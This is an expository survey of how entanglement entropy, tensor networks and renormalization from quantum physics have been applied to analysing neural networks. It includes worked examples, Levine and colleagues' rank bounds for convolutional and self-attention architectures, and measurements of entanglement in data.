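# Entanglement measures, tensor networks and renormalization as tools for interpreting neural networks

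## Entanglement entropy, tensor networks and renormalization explained from the start

Entanglement entropy, tensor networks and renormalization are mathematical tools from the physics of many interacting quantum particles, where the full description of a system is usually too large to write down. Since about 2013, researchers have applied all three to neural networks, often hoping to learn how a trained network works. Almost all of these networks run on ordinary computers and contain no quantum states, so "entanglement" in them is a number calculated from a table of other numbers.

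Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its aim as finding the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a network's behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out part of the computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that mechanistic work must also support causal claims by intervening on the internals, for instance by deleting or swapping them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

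We can read every weight in a neural network, but the function those weights define is too large to write out. There are 2^784, or roughly 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, about the smallest size that researchers use, and a complete table of a classifier's answers would need a row for each. Physicists ran into the same problem long ago. Orús (2013), in *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks*, points out that describing the state of N two-level particles takes 2^N numbers, but that the low-energy states of many realistic systems occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible states, because particles interact mostly with their neighbours. Tensor networks are designed to represent the states in that corner. Much of the work below tries to determine empirically whether the functions that neural networks learn occupy a similar corner of the space of possible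 functions.

### Tensors and contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The table of all outputs of a function with N inputs is a tensor with N indices, one per input.

Contraction means summing over an index that two tensors share. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example, where C(i,k) = Σ_j A(i,j) B(j,k) sums over the shared index j and leaves i and k open. A tensor network is a large tensor written as many small tensors joined in this way, and contracting the network means carrying out the sums to recover the large tensor or some entry of it. The bond dimension of a shared index, usually written χ or D, is the number of values the index can take. It limits how much correlation the network can represent across that index.

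Most neural networks are not tensor networks, because they apply functions such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while contraction only multiplies and adds. Researchers therefore have to choose what to treat as the tensor. They can use the table of a network's outputs, the weights of a layer, or a whole model designed without such functions, such as one made of bilinear layers. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results element by element.

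### Cuts, singular values and entropy

A cut divides the indices of a tensor into two groups. Let a stand for all the indices on one side and b for all those on the other; the tensor is now a matrix M(a,b). The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

M(a,b) = Σ_k σ_k u_k(a) v_k(b),

a weighted sum of terms, each of which is a function of a alone times a function of b alone. The weights σ_k are the singular values. They are never negative, and the u_k are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, as are the v_k. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix. If the rank is 1, the table is a plain product and the two sides are independent factors.

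Entanglement entropy measures how far the table is from that. Square the singular values, divide by their total so that they add up to 1, and call the results p_k. The entropy is then Shannon's formula from information theory,

S = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

with the convention, which Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó (2025), in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, justify as a limit, that 0 ln 0 counts as 0. Tables of two rows and two columns are small enough to work by hand:

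| Rows of the table | Singular values | p | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (3, 6) | 7.07 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | ≈ 0.325 |

The table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) is the column (1, 3) times the row (1, 2), so it needs only one term and its entropy is zero. For the table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the squared singular values are 9 and 1 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325. This table has rank 2, like the one with two equal singular values, but less than half the entropy. We can therefore read e^S as an effective number of terms, which is 2 when two terms have equal weight and about 1.38 for this table, where one term dominates.

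The same weights also determine how much error simplifying a table introduces. Ulrich Schollwöck's review *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010) uses the standard fact that keeping the D largest singular values gives the best approximation in the 2-norm, meaning the smallest total squared error. That error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, which here is 10 per cent of the total if one drops the smaller term. This measure has a drawback for neural networks because it weighs every possible input equally, and nearly all possible images are noise that the network will never receive.

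### How coding changes the answer

In quantum mechanics the entries of the table are amplitudes, and the theory specifies how to square and normalize them. For a classical function, someone has to choose which numbers go into the table, and that choice can matter more than the function. An example is XOR, a logical function that takes two bits and returns "true" when exactly one of them is 1.

If we write "false" as 0 and "true" as 1, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the entropy is ln 2, the largest value a two-by-two table can have. If we instead write "false" as +1 and "true" as −1, the rows become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This table is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), so its rank is 1 and its entropy is 0.

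The two codings represent the same logical function and are related by f₀₁ = (1 − f±)/2, so the 0/1 table is a constant table plus a multiple of the ±1 table. Both of these tables are plain products, and here they have equal weight. In a neural network, changing the coding changes the scale and offset of the last layer, and every classification stays the same if the decision threshold moves accordingly.

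The entropy is therefore nonzero when the particular numbers in the table don't factor as a product, which is different from the inputs interacting in the everyday sense. The ±1 version of XOR has zero entropy, although either input alone gives no clue to the output. Addition of two bits, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), has an entropy of about 0.13, even though it involves no interaction between the inputs.

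Reordering the rows, or rotating the space on one side of the cut, does not change the singular values, so the rank and entropy stay the same. Stretching one side unevenly preserves the rank but changes the entropy, and adding a constant to the outputs can change both.

### Matrix product states

A matrix product state (MPS), which numerical analysts call a tensor train, is a tensor network whose small tensors form a chain, one for each index of the large tensor. A single cut describes one division of the inputs, whereas an MPS covers all the cuts along the chain at once.

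Take a function of four bits, a table of 16 numbers. Arrange the table as a matrix with 2 rows for x₁ and 8 columns for the other three bits, and compute its SVD. The vectors u_k become the first small tensor. Multiply the singular values into what remains, which is now a matrix with a new index k for rows and 8 columns. Regroup it so that k and x₂ together label the rows and the last two bits label the columns, then repeat. Three SVDs turn the table into four small tensors, and

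f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = A₁(x₁) A₂(x₂) A₃(x₃) A₄(x₄),

where A₁ is a row vector, A₂ and A₃ are matrices and A₄ is a column vector. Each bit selects which version of its matrix to use, and multiplying the four together gives the output.

Every tensor can be written exactly in this form, but doing so may save no space. In *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks*, Misguich (2026) converts a random table over 14 two-valued indices and gets bond dimensions of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 in the middle, the largest possible. The form saves space when the bond dimensions stay small. For example, a chain over 100 bits with bond dimension 10 has about 20,000 entries, while the full table has 2^100, or about 10^30. Misguich also describes tensor cross interpolation, which builds the chain without starting from the full table. For a fixed number of values per index, it needs a number of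 function evaluations proportional to Nχ². Researchers could apply it to a neural network by querying the network on selected inputs, but it works only if a chain with small bond dimensions fits the function the network computes.

Small bonds can also be easy to interpret. One example is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of N bits is 1. Misguich writes the quantum state with this pattern as a chain of bond dimension 2. The shared index acts as one bit of memory, and its value shows whether a 1 has already occurred further left.

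That reading depends on a favourable choice of tensors, however. Inserting any invertible matrix X followed by its inverse between two neighbouring tensors, and absorbing one into each, can change the entries completely without changing the function. Physicists call this gauge freedom. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, note that standard orthogonality conditions restrict this freedom and yield a canonical form. Unlike individual entries, the singular values across each cut don't depend on the gauge.

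The link between bond dimension and entropy takes only a few lines. Cut the chain at one bond of dimension χ. Everything to the left is a function L_k(a) and everything to the right a function R_k(b), so the whole tensor is Σ_k L_k(a) R_k(b) with k running from 1 to χ. A sum of χ products has rank at most χ, which leaves at most χ nonzero weights p_k. Shannon entropy over χ possibilities is greatest when all are equal, and its value is then ln χ. Hence

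S ≤ ln χ

for every bond. A function with entropy S across some cut therefore needs a bond of dimension at least e^S there. The converse is weaker: a table with one large singular value and a thousand tiny ones has low entropy and still needs a large bond for an exact description, though a small one may do for an approximate description.

The order of the inputs along the chain is also arbitrary, and Misguich warns that it can have a significant effect on efficiency. In a made-up example, f equals 1 when x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄, and 0 otherwise. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, the middle cut gives a four-by-four identity matrix, with entropy ln 4 ≈ 1.386. In the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄, f is a product of one function for each side of the middle cut, so the entropy is 0. With 20 matched pairs, placing all the first members before their partners requires a bond dimension of 2^20, just over a million,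 while keeping each pair adjacent requires 2.

### Area laws and networks beyond the chain

How entropy grows with the size of a region determines which tensor network can represent a tensor with few parameters. Entropy grows in proportion to the number of indices in the region under a volume law, but only with the size of the region's boundary under an area law. Orús reports that a random quantum state most likely follows a volume law, whereas the low-energy states of systems with short-range interactions and an energy gap above the lowest state follow an area law.

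On a line, the boundary of a stretch is its two end points, so under an area law the entropy levels off as the stretch grows, and a chain with a fixed bond dimension can hold it. On a square grid, the boundary of a block with side L has length 4L. It cuts 4L bonds of a grid-shaped tensor network with bond dimension D, which allows an entropy of up to 4L ln D. A chain that winds through the same grid like a snake has only one bond at a cut across the full width. By the cap above, that bond's dimension must grow exponentially with the width, and Misguich puts the practical limit at about 12 sites. Flattening an image into a row of pixels risks the same problem.

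Other layouts suit other patterns of correlation. A tree tensor network joins pairs of inputs in one layer of tensors, pairs of those pairs in the next, and so on up to a root. Cutting off a branch severs one bond, so the entropy between that branch and everything else is at most ln χ. The weakness is that two neighbouring inputs may sit on different main branches and connect only through the root.

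The multi-scale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA) fixes this by using two kinds of tensor in every layer. Disentanglers act across the borders between neighbouring groups of indices and remove short-range correlation. Isometries then merge each group into a single index for the next layer. Tensors further from the inputs encode correlations over longer distances. On a line, a MERA with a fixed bond dimension can represent entropy that grows as the logarithm of a region's length, which is more than an area law permits. This growth occurs at critical points, where a system has structure at every scale.

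Tensor networks with loops are generally harder to contract than chains and trees, which one can contract from the ends inwards. According to Misguich, the scalar product of two chains of length N takes a number of steps proportional to Nχ³. No efficient exact method is known for a generic grid, and there is good reason to expect none for networks in general. One can turn a logical formula into a network by making a tensor for each clause, with entry 1 where the clause holds and 0 where it fails, and joining the clauses that share a variable. Contracting this network sums over all assignments and so counts those that satisfy the formula. A fast method for every network would therefore solve every such counting problem quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible. In practice, people contract networks approximately or use networks with few loops. The order of the sums also matters.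 Orús shows a contraction of three tensors where the number of steps is proportional to D⁴ if the sums are done in one order and D⁵ in another.

### Renormalization

Renormalization is a way to find which features of a system still matter at larger scales. It repeats two operations, coarse-graining (averaging out the finest detail) and rescaling.

The standard setting is a toy magnet made of spins, variables that are either +1 or −1. The coarse-graining step divides a square grid of spins into blocks of three by three and replaces each block with one spin carrying the majority sign, which reduces the block's 512 possible arrangements to two. The new spins are three times as far apart, so shrinking all distances by a factor of three restores the original spacing. The interactions between spins change in strength and kind, and physicists track these changes from step to step.

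On a line the calculation is exact. Let neighbouring spins prefer to agree with strength K, so that the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of e^(K s s′) over neighbouring pairs. Group the spins in blocks of two and keep one from each block, summing over both values of the other. The survivors again interact only with their neighbours, with a new strength K′ given by

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

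Starting from K = 1, successive steps reduce K to about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Each step halves the distance over which spins are correlated, measured in the new spacing, so at large enough scales the spins look independent.

A fixed point is a system that the step leaves unchanged. Here there are two: K = 0, where the spins are independent, and infinite K, where they are all aligned. A quantity is relevant at a fixed point if small departures from it grow with each step, and irrelevant if they shrink. Near perfect alignment, 1 − tanh K roughly doubles at every step, so a small amount of disorder is relevant there. Near K = 0, a small K shrinks with each step, so it is irrelevant. The square grid has another fixed point between these two, the critical point, where patterns look statistically alike at all scales. Materials with different microscopic details can behave the same way near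 the critical point because those differences are irrelevant.

Cutting off small singular values along a chain is related to this procedure, as Schollwöck's review explains, but an SVD keeps whatever contributes most to the table, while renormalization keeps whatever survives at large distances. Some physicists have also argued that deep learning is itself a form of renormalization, a further claim that needs separate treatment.

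### Four tests

We can easily draw a neural network as a tensor diagram or call its layers length scales. To check whether this teaches us anything about the network, we can ask four questions about each case.

1. Can one compute the quantity on a trained network? Many results concern the training data, or everything an architecture could represent with any weights whatever. These can be good theorems, but they don't distinguish a network that has learned its task from one that hasn't.

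2. Does the quantity survive arbitrary choices of coding and ordering? XOR fails to keep its entropy when "true" changes from 1 to −1. Weights raise the same problem, since one can renumber a layer's hidden neurons without changing what the network computes. Tarasov and colleagues observe that splitting a matrix's dimensions into different factors gives different decompositions, each with its own rank. Barez and colleagues ask for stability more generally: a finding should hold up under changes of random seed, small changes of settings and rewording of the input.

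3. Does it add anything to ordinary rank or correlation? Entanglement entropy is a function of singular values, which statisticians and engineers use without any reference to physics. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's chronic faults, and a physical vocabulary makes it easier to overlook them.

4. Does it predict or change behaviour? A quantity may track something real and have no role in the computation. Barez and colleagues recommend removing the parts that an explanation singles out, measuring the damage, and comparing it with the damage from removing random parts of the same size. A successful forecast, for example of which network will learn a task, is also evidence of use, though it leaves the mechanism open.

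Passing one test doesn't imply passing the next. For example, the singular value spectrum of a weight matrix is easy to compute and doesn't change when neurons are renumbered, but it may be unrelated to what the model does. From here on, "metaphor" means an analogy that passes none of the four tests.

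## Entanglement as a bound on what an architecture can represent

A neural network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, limits which functions the network can represent, whatever weights training produces. From 2017 onwards, Yoav Levine, Amnon Shashua and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used the link between bond dimension and entanglement to look for such limits. If an architecture can represent only a limited amount of entanglement between two parts of its input, it cannot represent a function with more.

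### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) analyses convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are related to the convolutional network, the standard design for images. A convolutional network computes several numbers, called channels, at each position in an image, then merges neighbouring positions into one, which is called pooling. It repeats both steps until it can assign the whole image to a class. Ordinary convolutional networks use the rectifier and pool by taking a maximum or an average, whereas convolutional arithmetic circuits have no rectifier after the first layer and pool by multiplication.

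Such a circuit applies M functions to each of N image patches, which turns every patch into a vector of M numbers. A weight matrix mixes the M channels at each position into r₀ channels. Pooling then multiplies the vectors at two neighbouring positions channel by channel. Another weight matrix produces r₁ channels, another pooling step halves the number of positions, and so on until one position remains. A final linear layer gives a score for each class.

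Since the circuit only multiplies and adds the patch vectors, each score has the form

h(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) f_{d₁}(x₁) ⋯ f_{d_N}(x_N),

where f_d is the d-th of the M functions and every d runs from 1 to M. The tensor A has M^N entries, or 10^64 for 64 patches and ten functions. The circuit never writes them out, because each entry is a polynomial in a much smaller number of weights.

This makes the circuit a tree tensor network for A. Each weight matrix is a tensor with two indices, and each pooling step is a tensor with three indices that equals 1 when all three agree and 0 otherwise. The bond dimensions are the numbers of channels. Other researchers have since built similar trees from bilinear layers.

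### The minimal-cut bound

The bound S ≤ ln χ for a chain cut at one bond extends to any tensor network. Divide the inputs into two groups, and pick any set of bonds whose removal disconnects one group from the other. Contracting each side separately gives

M(a,b) = Σ_m X(a,m) Y(m,b),

where m stands for all the severed indices together. The rank can't exceed the number of values m takes, which is the product of the severed bond dimensions. This holds for every set of bonds that separates the groups, so the smallest product, the minimal cut, gives the tightest bound. The entropy is at most the logarithm of that product.

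Levine and colleagues also adapted a theorem by Cui and others to show when a circuit reaches the bound. If every bond dimension is a power of the same integer, the rank equals the minimal cut for all weights except a set of measure zero, which random weights will practically never fall in. For other bond dimensions they proved a weaker lower bound, and in simulations the rank rarely fell much below the minimal cut.

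A circuit on four bits is small enough to check by hand. We represent 0 as the vector (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), so that A is the table of outputs, and give both layers two channels. The first weight matrices leave the vectors unchanged. Pooling x₁ with x₂ gives (1, 0) if both bits are 0, (0, 1) if both are 1, and (0, 0) if they differ, and pooling x₃ with x₄ works the same way. The next layer's channels hold the sum and the difference of the two entries in each pooled vector. These channels are then pooled across the two pairs, and the final layer adds the pooled sum to half the pooled difference. The output is 1.5 when all four bits are equal, 0.5 when the bits match within each pair but the pairs differ from each other, and 0 otherwise.

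A cut between the pairs puts x₁ and x₂ on one side and x₃ and x₄ on the other. One bond of dimension 2 joins each pair to the rest of the tree, so the rank is at most 2 and the entropy at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The nonzero part of the table has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with singular values 2 and 1, so its rank is 2 and its entropy is about 0.50. A cut that puts x₁ and x₃ on one side and x₂ and x₄ on the other has to sever a bond within each pair, which raises the rank bound to 2 × 2 = 4 and the entropy bound to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The nonzero part of the table is then diagonal with entries 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so its rank is 4 and its entropy is about 1.02.

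One of the exceptions occurs in the same circuit when the final layer adds the whole pooled difference instead of half. The diagonal becomes 2, 0, 0, 2 and the rank drops to 2. Any slight change to the weight on the pooled difference restores rank 4.

The bound also shows what depth contributes. A shallow circuit with k channels pools all N positions through a single tensor that forces all its indices to be equal, so every cut through that tensor allows a rank of at most k. In the deep circuit, a cut that separates every input from its neighbour crosses N/2 bonds and allows a rank that grows exponentially with N. To match that rank, the shallow circuit needs exponentially many channels. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua had already proved this by other means, but the graph shows it almost immediately.

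### Choosing layer widths

A bond's position in the tree determines which correlations it limits. With eight inputs and three layers of r₀, r₁ and r₂ channels, the maximum rank is min(r₂, r₁, r₀², M⁴) across the cut between the left and right halves, and min(r₀, M)⁴ across the cut that separates the two inputs in each neighbouring pair. For M = 4, setting (r₀, r₁, r₂) to (4, 2, 2) gives a maximum rank of 2 between the halves and 256 between neighbours, while (2, 4, 4) gives 4 between the halves and 16 between neighbours.

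From this, Levine and colleagues drew advice on how to set layer widths. If the important features span about D positions, the channels in layers up to log₂ D (rounded up) matter more than those in deeper layers. If the network has to compare distant parts of the image, narrow late layers are a bottleneck and should be widened.

They tested the advice on ordinary convolutional networks with rectifiers and max pooling, which the theorems don't cover. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, placed at random on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels. The digits were 8 pixels wide in one task and 32 in the other. The two networks compared had the same total number of weights. One had its widest layers near the input, with channel numbers in the ratio 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, and the other had the reverse. The network with wide early layers did better on small digits, and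 the other did better on large ones. The gap narrowed as both networks grew.

The analysis predicted which of two networks would learn a task better, which few methods in this field have done. It's less clear that the prediction required entanglement. Three pooling steps shrink an 8-pixel digit to about one position, so someone who had never heard of entanglement might well put the channels where the network assembles the digit. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that Cohen and Shashua had already used matrix rank to study these circuits, without identifying it as an entanglement measure. The physics added the graph, which turns a question about an enormous matrix into a count of bonds.

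### Overlapping windows and recurrent networks

The pooling windows in these circuits don't overlap, whereas successful convolutional networks slide their windows one step at a time, so each intermediate result feeds several windows in the next layer. Tensor networks can't reproduce this reuse directly, because contraction is linear in each tensor, while a product of two copies of a vector is quadratic in that vector.

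Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, avoided the problem by duplicating the inputs, so that a separate branch of the tensor network recomputes each copy. For a circuit with L layers and windows of width K, they proved that the maximum entanglement of a square region with side α is at least proportional to the smaller of α² and LKα, which gives a volume law for α below about LK. With 20 layers and windows 5 wide, this covers grids of up to about 100 by 100. The number of weights grows only as √N for N grid points.

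The same analysis applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory. With multiplication in place of the usual nonlinearity, a single recurrent layer is a matrix product state, so it obeys an area law. A second layer reuses each intermediate vector, and the maximum entropy then grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the region's length, as in a MERA.

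Both results concern the best case over all possible weights. Levine and colleagues suggest, from the success of deep recurrent networks, that text and speech may have critical, many-scale structure, but the theorem covers only what such a network could represent and is not evidence about text or speech. Their paper was addressed to physicists looking for better ways to represent quantum states.

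### Self-attention, depth and width

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, work on a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text. A self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in the sequence. For each position, it compares the query with every key, then adds up the values, weighted by the results. The length of the vectors is the network's width d, and the number of layers is its depth L. An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues found that, beyond about six layers, performance depended on the total number of weights and hardly at all on how designers divided them between depth and width.

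Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argued that there should be two regimes. They simplified the transformer by removing its rectifiers, its normalization and the softmax, which turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1. To support this simplification, they cited an experiment that moved all the rectifier layers to the end of the network. The rearranged network's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.82, compared with 18.63 ± 0.26 for the usual arrangement, so most of the mixing between positions seems to come from attention itself.

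The inputs are now continuous vectors, so the rank of a finite table no longer applies directly. Levine and colleagues use the separation rank, the smallest R for which

y(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ_{r=1}^{R} g_r(inputs in A) g′_r(inputs in B)

for some functions g and g′. It is the matrix rank extended to functions of continuous inputs. Evaluating y on a finite grid of points gives an ordinary matrix whose rank is a lower bound on R.

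Each simplified layer multiplies three copies of its input, one each for the query, key and value, so L layers compute a polynomial of degree 3^L. Counting monomials shows roughly why there are two regimes. When the degree n is much smaller than the number of variables d, there are about dⁿ monomials, up to a factor that depends on n. When n is much larger than d, there are about n^d, up to a factor that depends on d. Putting n = 3^L, the logarithm of the count grows like 3^L log d in the first case and like dL in the second. The changeover comes when 3^L is about equal to d, or

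L ≈ log₃ d.

The theorems confirm this pattern for almost all weights. Below the threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows exponentially with depth, and a shallower network would need a double-exponential increase in width to compute the same function. Above it, the logarithm lies between dL/2 and 2dL, apart from smaller corrections, so depth and width contribute equally. A somewhat shallower and wider network can then reach a higher separation rank, but its ability to reproduce the deeper network's function is conjectured, not proved. Unlike a convolutional tree, the simplified transformer has the same separation rank for every division of the positions into equal halves, because attention has no built-in preference for neighbours.

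To check the prediction, Levine and colleagues trained complete transformers, with all the omitted operations restored, at depths from 6 to 48 and sizes from about a million to 600 million weights. For a given number of weights, deeper networks had no advantage while they were narrow, and overtook shallower ones once both were wide enough. At the smallest sizes deeper networks actually did worse, which the theory had not predicted. For five depths, the researchers estimated the width at which a network starts losing to the next deeper one of the same size:

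| Layers L | Measured width at transition | 3^L |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 214 | 729 |
| 12 | 308 | 531,441 |
| 18 | 436 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 24 | 572 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 824 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

An exponential curve fits the measured transition widths well (R² = 0.998), but each extra layer multiplies the width by about 1.06, not by the 3 that the theory predicts. Although Levine and colleagues call the agreement quantitative as well as qualitative, only the exponential form agrees. Some difference is unsurprising, because the theory concerns separation rank in a simplified network and the experiment measures prediction error in a full one. But this difference is so large that the useful numbers come from the fit, not the theorem.

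They then extrapolated the fit to much larger models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The fit suggests 80 layers and a width of 13,500 for a network of that size, and 95 layers and a width of about 30,000 for one with a trillion weights. The networks used for the fit were at least 290 times smaller than GPT-3.

In a transformer, an embedding matrix turns each vocabulary item into a vector, and the rank of that matrix can't exceed the size of the vocabulary. A follow-up paper, *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), proves that, above the depth threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows with L times the smaller of the width and the embedding rank. Once the width exceeds the embedding rank, further widening adds little while extra layers still help, so the best ratio of depth to width depends on the vocabulary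 as well as on the number of weights. A model that reads text as single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, would reach this limit at a small width. The 2020 runs used a vocabulary of 2,000, well above the transition widths in the table, so the limit probably didn't affect the fit.

### Entropy in image tasks and trained networks

The bounds so far describe how much entanglement a network could supply. Zhang (2017), in *Entanglement Entropy of Target Functions for Image Classification and Convolutional Neural Network*, tried to estimate how much an image task demands. Consider an ideal classifier that outputs 1 for every black-and-white image of a cat and 0 for everything else, and divide the image into regions A and B. Zhang assumes that two cat images which agree throughout B also agree along the boundary in A. He also assumes that which contents of B would complete a cat depends only on a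 strip of A, r pixels wide, along the boundary. If the boundary has length ℓ, there are 2^{rℓ} possible strips. The table's rank is then at most 2^{rℓ}, so

S ≤ r ℓ ln 2,

which is an area law if r stays fixed as images grow.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the strip. The assumption holds for Zhang's example of recognizing images that contain only closed loops, where local checks are enough, but not for recognizing images whose right half mirrors their left. Every pixel in one half of a mirrored image has to match a pixel in the other, and for images of 28 by 28 pixels the entropy is 392 ln 2 ≈ 272, the largest possible value, even though the rule is easy for a person to learn. Zhang expects r to be small for simple tasks such as digit recognition but didn't measure it. Later researchers measured entanglement in datasets directly.

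Few studies have measured entanglement in trained networks. Anagiannis and Cheng (2021), in *Entangled q-Convolutional Neural Nets*, trained a version of the convolutional arithmetic circuit with added steps that rescale the numbers in each layer, so that repeated multiplication doesn't make them too large or too small. It classified 97 per cent of MNIST digits and 89 per cent of Fashion-MNIST clothing images correctly. They found that the entropy between the left and right halves of the image, and between the upper and lower halves, rose during training on both datasets. Across different starting weights and settings, networks with higher entropy tended to have lower error on the training objective.

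The entropies were only of the order of ln 2, equivalent to about two equally weighted terms. Anagiannis and Cheng conclude that entanglement is unlikely to limit performance on these tasks. That weakens the case for using a capacity bound to explain why such networks succeed or fail, at least on simple images. The correlation with error is also hard to interpret, because the entropy gives noise images as much weight as real ones, while Anagiannis and Cheng trust the network's probabilities only for inputs that resemble the training data. They also didn't alter the entropy to see whether performance changed.

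### Volume-law entanglement from small networks

The mirror-image task illustrates a more general objection, which is that a function can have enormous entanglement and still be easy for a neural network to compute. Some of the clearest evidence comes from neural quantum states, where physicists use a network to store an actual quantum state. The network takes an arrangement of particles as input and outputs its amplitude.

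One common choice is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a single layer of hidden units. For spins s equal to +1 or −1, each hidden unit multiplies the amplitude by 2 cosh(Σ w s), where the weights w can be complex. If a hidden unit connects to one spin on each side of a cut, with both weights equal to iπ/4, its factor is 2 when the spins are opposite and 0 when they are equal. The 2×2 matrix of these values has two equal singular values, so the pair has an entropy of ln 2. With N/2 such pairs across the cut, N weights produce an entropy of (N/2) ln 2, which is a volume law. A matrix product state would need a bond dimension of 2^{N/2} to represent the same state. Deng, Li and Das Sarma showed in 2017 that restricted Boltzmann machines with long-range connections can reach volume-law entanglement. According to Levine and colleagues, the number of weights needed for a two-dimensional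 system is proportional to N.

Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, made the objection precise. They consider functions of the form f(x,y) = g(φ_A(x), φ_B(y)), in which two encoders compress each side of the input into K numbers and a decoder g combines the results. If g only adds up products of matching entries, this is the ordinary decomposition into K product terms. If g is a polynomial of degree at most p in each side's numbers, the largest possible value of e^S is the binomial coefficient

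C(K + p, p) = (K + p)! / (K! p!).

For K = 10, this is 11 when p = 1 and 184,756 when p = 10. The function that checks whether two n-bit strings are identical, for example, has the maximum entropy, n ln 2. But a network whose units square their inputs can compute it exactly with a number of units proportional to n and a depth proportional to log n. Wang and colleagues code each bit as +1 or −1 and multiply the factors (1 + u_a v_a)/2 over all positions a, where u_a and v_a are the two strings' bits at position a.

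High entropy means that a sum of products across the cut would need many terms to represent the function. This makes a tensor network more complex, but a network that combines its inputs in other ways may still be simple.

### Which architectures rank can rule out

Wang and colleagues' own proof contains a reply to this objection. Any polynomial decoder of degree p is a sum of at most C(K + p, p) terms, each a monomial in one side's numbers times some function of the other's, so the rank of f can't exceed that number. Comparing two 20-bit strings requires a rank of 2^20 = 1,048,576, so a decoder with K = 10 and p = 10 can't do it, whatever the encoders compute. At degree 10, the smallest sufficient K is 13. The minimal cut rules out circuits that are too narrow in the same way. An architecture can't exactly represent a function whose rank exceeds the architecture's limit, even though high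 rank doesn't show that a network is complicated.

This reply relies on the network being a polynomial of limited degree, and it fails for a network with a single rectifier. Let x and y each take the values 1 to 100 and consider max(0, x − y). The table of its values, with a row for each x and a column for each y, has zeros on and above the diagonal and ones just below it, so its rank is 99. With n values the rank is n − 1, which grows without limit even though the network has only one unit. Most of the singular values are small, so a low-rank table can approximate the function well, but the theorems above bound exact rank. For ordinary networks with rectifiers, Levine and colleagues have experiments that agree with their 2017 theory but no corresponding bound.

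These results do best on stability, one of the four tests. Uneven scaling on either side of a cut can change entropy but not rank, and adding a constant to the output changes rank by at most 1. The results also led to two sets of predictions about layer sizes, which were partly successful, although the underlying quantity is ordinary matrix rank.

Entanglement bounds are least useful for describing a trained network. The theorems on circuits and self-attention hold for almost all weights, so a randomly initialized network typically has the same guaranteed rank as it will after training. That rank therefore can't be used to determine what the network has learned. Even for choosing an architecture, the bounds are useful only if one knows which correlations the task requires, and in 2017 Levine and colleagues left open how best to measure those correlations in natural data.

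## Entanglement in the data as a predictor of which network will learn it

Since then, two groups have tried to measure the correlations in data and use them to predict which networks will do well. One group worked with labelled recordings and tables, and the other with text.

### A tensor built from labelled examples

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that combine neighbouring inputs first, as convolutional networks do. Its theoretical model is a binary tree tensor network with N input features at its leaves and the same dimension R for every internal bond. Each feature is a short vector, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output is the predicted label.

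They describe the task by a data tensor,

D = (1/M) Σ_m y_m x₁^(m) ⊗ x₂^(m) ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ x_N^(m),

where m runs over M examples and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. This avoids two problems with a table of a network's outputs. The labels have a fixed coding, so nobody can change the entropy of XOR by renaming "true". Each input also counts only as often as it occurs, so images of pure noise drop out.

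D matters because of the hinge loss, a standard training penalty equal to max(0, 1 − y × output). If the features and weights are small enough to keep the output between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 − ⟨D, W⟩, where W is the network's own tensor and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. For a given length of W, this loss is lowest when W points in the same direction as D. Alexander and colleagues scale both tensors to length 1 and define an architecture's suboptimality as the smallest distance it can achieve between them. Suboptimality measures loss rather than accuracy, so a network can classify every example correctly while W is still some distance from D.

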